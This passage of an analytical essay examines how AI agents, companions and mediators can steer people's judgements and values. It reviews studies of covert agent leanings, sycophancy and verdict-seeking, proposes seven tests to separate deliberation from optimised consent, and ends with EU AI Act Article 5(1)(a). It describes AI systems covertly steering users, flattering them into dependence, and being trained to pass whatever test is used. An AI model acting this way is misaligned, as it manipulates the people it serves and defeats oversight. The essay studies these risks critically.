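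Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent of those surveyed rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

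That seems right, though the silence also has an innocent explanation. An analyst who has to justify using yield per hectare will normally give a reason, whoever first suggested it. People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which altered listing prices swayed estate agents' valuations of homes as much as students' valuations. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it.

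The trial can't distinguish participants who were persuaded by a good case for yield per hectare from those who deferred to the agent and let it continue. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which was more common. They deliberately gave the agent strong leanings, so everyday influence may be weaker. The sample was small, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

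Following the agent may often have been sensible. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 3 of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 analysts who chose to work without AI. Those 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

The trial is strong evidence that an agent can settle judgement calls that experts believe they are making themselves, but it isn't evidence that their values changed. An analyst who spends an hour weighting farms by production for a fictional cooperative may care just as much about small farmers the next day. She may have thought either option acceptable and saved her effort for something else. A change in values would have to appear in her later work, when no agent was arguing for that choice.

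### Asking for a verdict

People also ask AI about their own lives. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides such questions by whether the user asks for a verdict or for help reaching one. The examples below apply these categories to the invented town.

| Task | Oracle use | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Why did my neighbour ignore me? | What might explain it? |
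| Judging conduct | Am I selfish to oppose the blocks? | How might different people see it? |
| Choosing | Should I move away? | What are my options? |
| Writing | Write my objection to the council | Tidy up the objection I wrote |

The researchers used a language model to sort real prompts into these categories. In a set of 8,526 prompts and responses from 1,058 people, collected in 2026, 38 per cent of prompts were personal and subjective. More than 90 per cent of those about understanding people or judging conduct asked for a verdict, compared with about half of those about choosing or writing. Younger people, men and frequent users asked for verdicts more often.

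Longer-term evidence comes from 52 people who ran their chat histories through a tool that shared only the category labels with the researchers. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages asking for verdicts rose steadily over time, with a correlation of 0.80, though the correlation doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests to make a decision or interpret a situation became more common, while requests for a range of options became less common.

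Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role in which they used AI most often. As a group, they ranked asking AI to decide for them fourth among their uses, but it was the most common use in their histories. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to rely less on its verdicts.

This group doesn't represent the public, because the researchers recruited people who regularly used AI for personal questions, and most of those who qualified never finished the study. A prompt's wording is also an imperfect sign of deference. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may ignore the answer, or feel disappointed by it and realise what she wants. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's reactions to a coin flip can reveal preferences they already had. Asking AI to write an email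 to a professor about a late essay also counts as oracle use, though it leaves very little moral judgement to the AI.

Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious cases in their 1.5 million Claude conversations. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind involved a distorted view of reality. About one in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000 in total, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

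In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for a user over 50 to 100 exchanges, with instructions on how long to wait before sending each one. Some people who had sent such messages later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". That is a harm, but it also suggests that their values hadn't changed, since they were judging the messages by standards they still held. If their values had changed, they might not have regretted the messages.

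Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for such harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because different people began leaving ratings or because users trusted AI more. Sharma and colleagues say that not all deference is harmful. For example, they don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They think losing a skill matters when a person needs it to see her situation accurately, work out what she values or act on those values.

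### Flattery and company over weeks

Advice that always takes the user's side can harm their relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives, those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

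This is closer to a change of values than what most of the persuasion experiments found, because willingness to apologise reflects how much someone cares about another person compared with being right. But the experiments measured intentions soon after the advice. A participant might have apologised a week later, once she had calmed down or a friend had told her she was being unfair. Sycophancy may also encourage dependence over time. In a longer study of sycophantic AI, Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people and found that models biased towards one perspective led people to ask for more verdicts.

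The evidence on companionship is mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that people felt less lonely after each day's conversation during a week of use. This is a real benefit for someone with nobody to talk to that evening, but the findings don't show whether she will be less lonely in a year or whether she will contact other people.

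Longer trials have found less benefit. Fang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on users' social health or relationships, but those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more.

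Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with users, in trials with more than 3,500 people. People found models that did this to a moderate degree the most appealing and became most attached to them. A month of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health, although they showed signs of still wanting the AI's company. This suggests people can grow attached to a companion that does them little good. However, none of these trials found that a few weeks with a chatbot made the average user give up their friends.

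### Why dependence can bend wants

Philosophers have long worried that people who depend on someone more powerful come to want what suits that person. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft called independence "the grand blessing of life, the basis of every virtue". Women of her time needed men's favour for a livelihood, so they learned to be charming and docile instead of learning to reason. Men then treated these habits as evidence of women's nature.

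John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that a husband wants "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that men had used women's whole education to produce that willingness. A wife's contentment therefore couldn't justify the arrangement that had produced it. Economists later called such preferences endogenous.

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, and she has reason to watch his moods and flatter him. She can't make herself free by learning to want only what he allows.

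The company that runs an AI companion has a similar power over anyone who depends on it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, and users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it in February 2026. The users had some influence as customers but no right to take part in these decisions.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because Wollstonecraft's women had to please the men they depended on, whereas a chatbot's user doesn't have to please the chatbot. If the model is sycophantic, it flatters her instead. Convenience is therefore more likely than fear to change what she wants. She may come to prefer questions that the assistant answers well and company that fits around her schedule, and the provider benefits from both preferences.

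### Good dependence

Care ethicists think this tradition overvalues independence. Everyone begins life dependent on others, and most people will become dependent again through illness or frailty. Eva Feder Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theories of justice written for independent adults leave out dependent people and those who look after them. A carer always has more power than the person in her care, but Kittay considers this domination only when the carer misuses that power. Pettit would object that even if the carer never misuses it, the person in her care is relying on her goodwill.

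Dependence can also make people better at judging for themselves. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), argued that people learn to reason independently only because parents, teachers and friends correct them, and that even as adults they need friends to point out their mistakes. By this standard, a blind man who depends on an AI assistant to read his letters has more control over his life as a result. A shy woman who rehearses a hard conversation with a chatbot and then has it with her sister also benefits.

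Care ethics therefore gives a better test than independence does, because it focuses on what a particular dependence enables someone to do. Companion chatbots can still fail this test. The good friends MacIntyre had in mind tell people when they are wrong, which a sycophantic model does badly. People also learn to care by looking after others, and a chatbot doesn't need looking after.

### Doctors, priests and friends

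A patient usually follows her doctor's advice without checking the research, and a believer may let a priest settle a moral question. If such deference is acceptable, critics of AI have to explain how deferring to AI is different.

One difference is that the same AI model can advise many people, leaning the same way each time. Suppose 100 towns each hire an analyst to choose between two defensible options. If the analysts' own leanings are evenly divided, about 50 towns will choose each option. If all the analysts use a model that leans one way, and follow it as often as participants did in the trial, about 86 towns will choose the option it favours. An official who read their reports might mistake this agreement for strong independent evidence. *Doing more but learning less* (2024) summarises an argument by Messeri and Crockett, who warn that AI could similarly create "monocultures of knowing"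 in science, where researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI.

Doctors share leanings too, since they read the same textbooks, and a church teaches one doctrine to millions. But believers know roughly what their church teaches, whereas the participants in the trial did not know that their agent favoured one side.

Accountability also differs between AI and human advisers. A doctor can lose her licence, and a friend who gives terrible advice has to face the person who took it. Families have brought several lawsuits against AI companies after deaths that followed heavy chatbot use. But a user who gets ordinary bad advice about a marriage or a job can do little except switch to another product.

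Friends need each other, so each has some power over the other and some reason to keep the friendship fair. People have similar leverage, on a larger scale, over institutions that can't run without them. A company needs its users as a group but hardly needs any one of them. A doctor doesn't need a particular patient much either, which is partly why medicine has professional duties and licensing boards.

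These comparisons don't all favour people. Priests and doctors have abused their authority, and a friend may be jealous or unavailable. AI can also be tested in a way that human advisers can't, because researchers can ask a model the same moral question a thousand times, with the details changed, and measure which way it leans. But someone who asks a model whether to forgive her sister sees only one answer. Unless someone publishes the measurements, she can't tell what the model would have said to her sister.

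## Tests that separate deliberation from optimised consent

Someone who asks a model whether to forgive her sister may approve of its advice, enjoy the conversation and regard the decision as her own. All of this could be true whether the model helped her think or led her to an answer she would otherwise have rejected.

Approval can depend on when people give it. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate Claude conversations highly even when the conversations could distort their judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las conversaciones con la IA pueden "desempoderar"* (2026) adds that people who had made important decisions on such advice later saw it as bad. A council that measured approval only in the week of the vote would miss this kind of regret.

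Participants' satisfaction isn't a reliable test of deliberation either. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which groups worked on a charity allocation task, some with an AI facilitator. Participants consistently preferred the facilitated discussions, although facilitation didn't significantly improve consensus and could shift what the groups decided. They may have had good reasons, such as a more orderly conversation, but their preference doesn't show that the decisions were better.

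In the randomised trial where AI agents secretly favoured one option, analysts' sense of ownership did not indicate how much the agents had influenced them. OBOZ.UA reports that the agents influenced analysts who saw the final recommendation as mainly their own about as much as those who gave the agent the leading role. According to Mediafax, analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

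These reactions are weak evidence because people tend to have them whether or not the process steered them. A useful test should give different results in the two cases. The seven below are a proposal, not an established standard, and they apply most easily to the invented town:

1. Reversal: if the system had leaned the other way, would residents have agreed to something else?
2. Disclosure: do they still agree after learning how the agreement came about?
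3. Refusal: could their objections have changed the plan or stopped it?
4. Reasons: can they state and answer the strongest opposing case without help?
5. Independence: do they hold the same view after time and discussion away from the system?
6. Capacity: do they deliberate better or worse afterwards?
7. Objective: who chose the system's target, and does changing people count as success?

### Reversing the lean

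Suppose the council is choosing between policy A, the blocks near the station, and policy B, smaller houses at the edge of town. It fixes the text of both and randomly assigns each resident to one of two versions of the system, which differ only in the policy they favour. After talking to the system, each resident accepts one policy. Of the residents who talk to the version favouring A, 70 per cent accept A. Of those who talk to the version favouring B, 35 per cent accept A and 65 per cent accept B.

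The gap in support for A is 35 percentage points. Because residents were randomly assigned a version, the lean must have caused the gap, apart from sampling error. The text of the policies was the same for everyone, so better drafting can't explain it. With 100 residents in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way, and with 20 it is about 29. If residents also discuss the policies with one another, the council should randomise whole discussion groups, because their members' answers will not be independent.

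In this example, the lean also determines the result. The council could have announced a majority for either policy, depending on which version it used, so neither majority gives it much authority to build.

The gap doesn't show how many people the lean affected. If nobody reacted against it, 35 per cent of residents would accept A whichever version they got, 30 per cent would reject it either way, and 35 per cent would follow the system. But some people may dislike being pushed and choose the opposite. If 10 per cent do, 45 per cent must be following the system to produce the same gap, so the answers of 55 per cent depend on the lean. The figures are compatible with the lean affecting anywhere from 35 to 95 per cent of residents.

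To find out which version moved people, the council needs a third group that reads both policies without talking to the system. If half of that group accept A, the version favouring A raised acceptance by 20 points and the version favouring B lowered it by 15. If 68 per cent accept A, the version favouring A made almost no difference, and the version favouring B produced nearly all of the gap.

We also can't tell from the gap how the lean worked. Residents may have deferred to the system, tired of arguing with it, or responded sensibly to good arguments that only one version gave them. They may have changed their beliefs about rents without changing any of their values. The gap doesn't show which policy is better either.

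A small gap can be falsely reassuring. If both versions tend to praise new buildings, switching between A and B won't reveal it, so the council should also test a version that favours building nothing. The test also raises an ethical problem because it deliberately steers some residents, so the council should run it as a pilot with volunteers, tell them about it afterwards, and hold the binding vote separately.

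### Disclosure and refusal

To test disclosure, the council could tell a random half of the residents that the system chose five of twenty facts because those five raised approval, and then show them the other fifteen. Both halves would vote again. If approval fell from 70 to 50 per cent among the residents who were told, and from 70 to 68 per cent among the rest, about 18 points of the agreement would have depended on people not knowing how the council obtained it, which would count against the process.

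Approval might also fall because people distrust anything that involves AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups made corporate decisions. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased a minority member's private objections and posted them among its own counterarguments, so nobody could tell them apart. This hid the dissenter's authorship, but it also led the group to devalue the message as AI-generated. The council could check for this reaction by telling a third group of residents only that the system used AI.

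Steering can also work despite disclosure. Warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't prevent it from shifting their attitudes. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, even though researchers had told participants in advance that they would be talking to AI. But telling people that they are talking to AI discloses much less than telling them what it is trying to achieve and what it has left out. A good disclosure test would include all three.

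For the refusal test, the council first lists the ways the rules allow the process to end and checks whether residents can end it by saying no. A system that keeps asking until it gets a yes fails, because repetition alone can get approval from most people who dislike the plan, as in the earlier calculation. The council should also trace what happened to a random sample of objections. It counts against the process if no objection could have changed a draft, or if the council had already signed the building contract.

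A formal right to refuse can be misleading if people are afraid to use it. In the experiment on minority views, relaying dissenters' objections increased participation but made the dissenters feel less safe and less satisfied. A council that counted only how many people spoke would have called this an improvement. A rule that lets any one resident block a plan passes the refusal test, but it also lets anyone who prefers the status quo decide the outcome.

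### Reasons

A resident who accepts policy A should be able to explain why someone sensible might choose B. The council could test this some days later by asking her to write, without AI, the strongest case against her choice and then answer it. People who support B would judge whether she had described their case fairly. (The economist Bryan Caplan calls a similar exercise an ideological Turing test.) Many people can't do this for views they formed in ordinary ways, so the council should set the same task for residents who never used the system. If the system's users do clearly worse, or mostly repeat its sentences, that counts against the system.

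The test favours people who write well. A man who has lived on the old street for sixty years may know what the town would lose but be unable to put it in an essay, so he should be allowed to answer aloud. The test can also pass someone who has memorised a good rebuttal, since the system could supply both the opposing case and an easy answer to it. Follow-up questions from a real opponent would make it harder to pass by memorisation.

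Advice can also match a person's conclusion without matching her reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by giving each participant three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers build the advisers from her own value profile. One matches both the decision her values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. She chooses which she would rather ask, and then which, if any, she would consult, let draft a message for her or allow to act for her. A test that compared only decisions would rate the first two advisers equally, even though the second reasons from values she doesn't share.

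### What happens afterwards

To test independence, the council would ask the system's users again six months after the vote, once they had discussed housing with people who hadn't used it. It would compare their answers with those of residents who had never used the system, because a rise in rents or a local scandal could change everyone's view. If approval among users falls from 70 to 45 per cent while other residents' views stay the same, much of the original agreement depended on contact with the system.

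But people also forget good reasons, as Fishkin and colleagues say of deliberative polls. Influence can also last without being legitimate. In Free Malaysia Today's report, David Rand, a senior author of the election studies, says that a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month. The chatbots had instructions to persuade, so this shows only that some of the persuasion lasted. If most of the town uses the same assistant, residents may also have nobody independent to talk to.

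Capacity concerns people's ability to deliberate about other questions. The council could randomly assign residents to the system or to an ordinary meeting, and later have both groups discuss a new question, such as a bus route, without AI. Coders who didn't know which group they were reading would score how well people justified their claims and responded to one another. A lower score for the system's users would count against the system. One consultation is probably too short to change anyone's skills much, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about the effects of ten years of use. A higher score wouldn't rule out steering, because people can become better debaters while someone steers them, as members of a political sect often do.

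Some developers aim to improve people's own ability to deliberate. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI personas grounded in human voices to help people learn how to find consensus amid real disagreement, whereas many systems write the consensus for them. Such a tool should be judged mainly by how well its users can find consensus without it.

### Who chose the target

The council can apply the objective test before anyone talks to the system. It needs the contract, the definition of the training reward and the figures the supplier uses to choose between versions. It then asks whether the system's score would rise if residents came to like the plan more but the plan stayed the same. If so, changing people counts as success. The housing system has this fault, which is worse if whoever chose the target also benefits when residents agree.

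One remedy is to have people who have not talked to the system rate the plan. Suppose 70 per cent of its users approve the final draft, but only 52 per cent of a random sample of non-users do after reading the same document. The council should use the 52 per cent figure to score the system. Influencing its users would then not directly raise the system's score, though it could still learn to write plans that mislead new readers.

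Documents can also mislead, because a developer may state one aim and train for another. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* warns that an AI facilitator could come to satisfy the organisers instead of the group. A process that seeks agreement can still be legitimate. A door-to-door campaigner, for example, wants residents to agree with him, but they know that and can hear from his opponents.

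### The objection from good teaching

A good teacher might fail the reversal test. Suppose a history teacher flips a coin before each class to decide whether to argue that a treaty was just or unjust. If she argues well, the classes will end up disagreeing. A dull teacher would produce a smaller gap, so the test seems to penalise people who are good at explaining things.

Part of the answer is that this teacher is acting as an advocate. Someone teaching a disputed question well would present both sides, so reversing her private opinion should change little. A mediator that claims to be neutral should meet the same standard.

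On settled questions, good students can check what they hear. A maths teacher who argues that 91 is prime will stop convincing the class as soon as somebody divides it by seven. If half the students start with the right answer, honest teaching might raise the share to 95 per cent, while arguing for the wrong answer might only lower it to 45. This difference suggests that the students are responding to reasons and not just to the teacher. The council can look for the same pattern in residents' beliefs about rents, but no calculation settles how much an old street matters.

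For disputed questions, the council could have each group talk to the other version of the system afterwards. If acceptance of A in the two groups moves from 70 and 35 per cent to 54 and 51, the groups differed mostly because each had heard half of the arguments. If it moves only to 66 and 40, the order of the conversations still matters, and the council has more reason to worry.

Some of the objection survives these replies. The friend who talked Nguyen into jazz might have talked him into opera if she had loved that instead, and she would have done nothing wrong. But he could have refused, and he went on to develop his own taste. Nobody treated his conversion as authority to do anything, either, whereas the council treats approval as permission to build. A failed reversal test is therefore a reason to look harder at the process, and it isn't enough on its own to condemn it. (Young children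 can't yet weigh an opposing case, so their upbringing needs a different standard.)

### Three processes compared

The table applies the tests to three processes: a human-run citizens' assembly (judged mainly by the Dallas weekend and similar forums), the Habermas Machine (an AI mediator), and a personal assistant. "Unknown" marks questions that the studies described earlier don't answer, though other research may answer some of them.

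| Test | Citizens' assembly | AI mediator | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Unknown | Unknown: the lean of its statements didn't significantly predict how groups moved, but researchers didn't randomise the lean | Fails in the analysts' trial, where 86 per cent of choices followed the agent |
| Disclosure | Unknown | Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements; unknown whether agreement survives an explanation of how it selects them | Unknown for ordinary advice |
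| Refusal | Mostly passes: people can go on disagreeing, but can't replace the proposals | Partly passes: critiques can change the draft, but each round produces a group statement | Users can ignore it or leave, less easily if they depend on it |
| Reasons | Promising: the Deliberative Reason Index usually rises, but it doesn't test the opposing case | Unknown: participants never answer one another directly | Doubtful: most analysts repeated the agent's arguments |
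| Independence | Weak: attitudes in Dallas largely drifted back | Unknown | Unknown for ordinary advice |
| Capacity | People became more politically active; unknown whether they deliberate better | Unknown | Unknown for deliberation; regular users asked for more verdicts over time |
| Objective | Organisers set the agenda, but a deliberative poll doesn't require agreement | Doubtful: developers chose predicted endorsement as the target | Doubtful: the company sets the target, and user approval may be part of it |

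The human-run assembly doesn't pass every test, so it would be unfair to reject an AI mediator for failing one. The assembly's main advantage is that organisers can call it a success even if participants don't agree. The assistant has the clearest failure, though only in a trial whose agent was deliberately given strong leanings.

No single test is enough, because a bad process can pass any one of them. The cult that taught Elsa to love jazz could make her devotion last for years and train her to rebut every critic, so it might pass the tests of independence and reasons while making it almost impossible for her to leave. A council could run a strictly neutral system, find no reversal gap, and still build the blocks even if everyone objected.

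A supplier could also train a system to pass whichever test the council relied on. If payment depended on approval lasting six months, the supplier would have a reason to make the system's influence last that long, which would repeat the original problem with a different target. Using several tests makes this harder, especially if the supplier doesn't know the details in advance.

The tests differ in weight, so a simple count of passes and failures would be misleading. A process that can't end in refusal has not obtained consent, even if it passes every other test. A view that fades within a year is weaker evidence of a problem, because it may concern something people rarely think about. The most worrying experimental result would be a large reversal gap among people who can't state the opposing case and who change their minds once they learn what the system left out.

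### What EU law forbids

The European Union already has a legal test for some of this influence. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, forbids AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. The guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 break the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
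2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the rule can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, such as the council. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation.

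Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that lawmakers broadened the rule from the Commission's first proposal and that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because these can win approval during training on human feedback, which is close to the worry about optimised consent. However, they exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

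Like the reversal test, the third condition compares what people decided with what they would otherwise have decided. But to prove a breach, an authority that found a 35-point gap would still have to show that the system used a forbidden technique, that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was likely.

The housing system might use a forbidden technique even if everything it told residents was true. The guidelines draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. They also treat openness about a system's aims as a sign of lawful persuasion, and the town's system didn't tell residents why it had chosen its five facts. Proving harm would be much harder, because the main types the guidelines list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a resident who has happily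 stopped caring about an old street has probably suffered none of them.

The rule can cover gradual influence. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and that the cumulative effects of many actions matter. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. The rule may still miss slow changes that leave people content and healthy, such as a user losing interest in her neighbours' opinions after a hundred small verdicts from an AI. It may also miss a slight bias spread across millions of conversations. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected counts when judging harm, but the effect on each individual should be significant. Because the rule concerns behaviour, it is even harder to apply to a change of values that hasn't yet altered any decision.

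One of the Commission's examples shows the difference between preventing harm and protecting deliberation. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission thinks the rule doesn't forbid this, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By Mele's standard, hidden messages that bypass a smoker's judgement would be objectionable even if they helped her live longer. The Commission does give weight to consent elsewhere, saying that subliminal techniques for learning a language are not manipulative if the system is open about them and the learner freely agrees.

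The guidelines treat labels on chatbots and deepfakes as a way to reduce deception. But according to a footnote, people may still be deceived despite the labels, and the ban could then apply. This agrees with the evidence that steering can still work after disclosure.

The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the rule because the prohibitions carry the Act's highest fines. A ban on every AI influence that changed what people value would also cover a tutor that taught someone to love poetry. But the invented council could comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still obtain the kind of consent that the seven tests are meant to detect. To get better evidence of what residents thought, it could write the tests into its supplier contract and run them before the vote.
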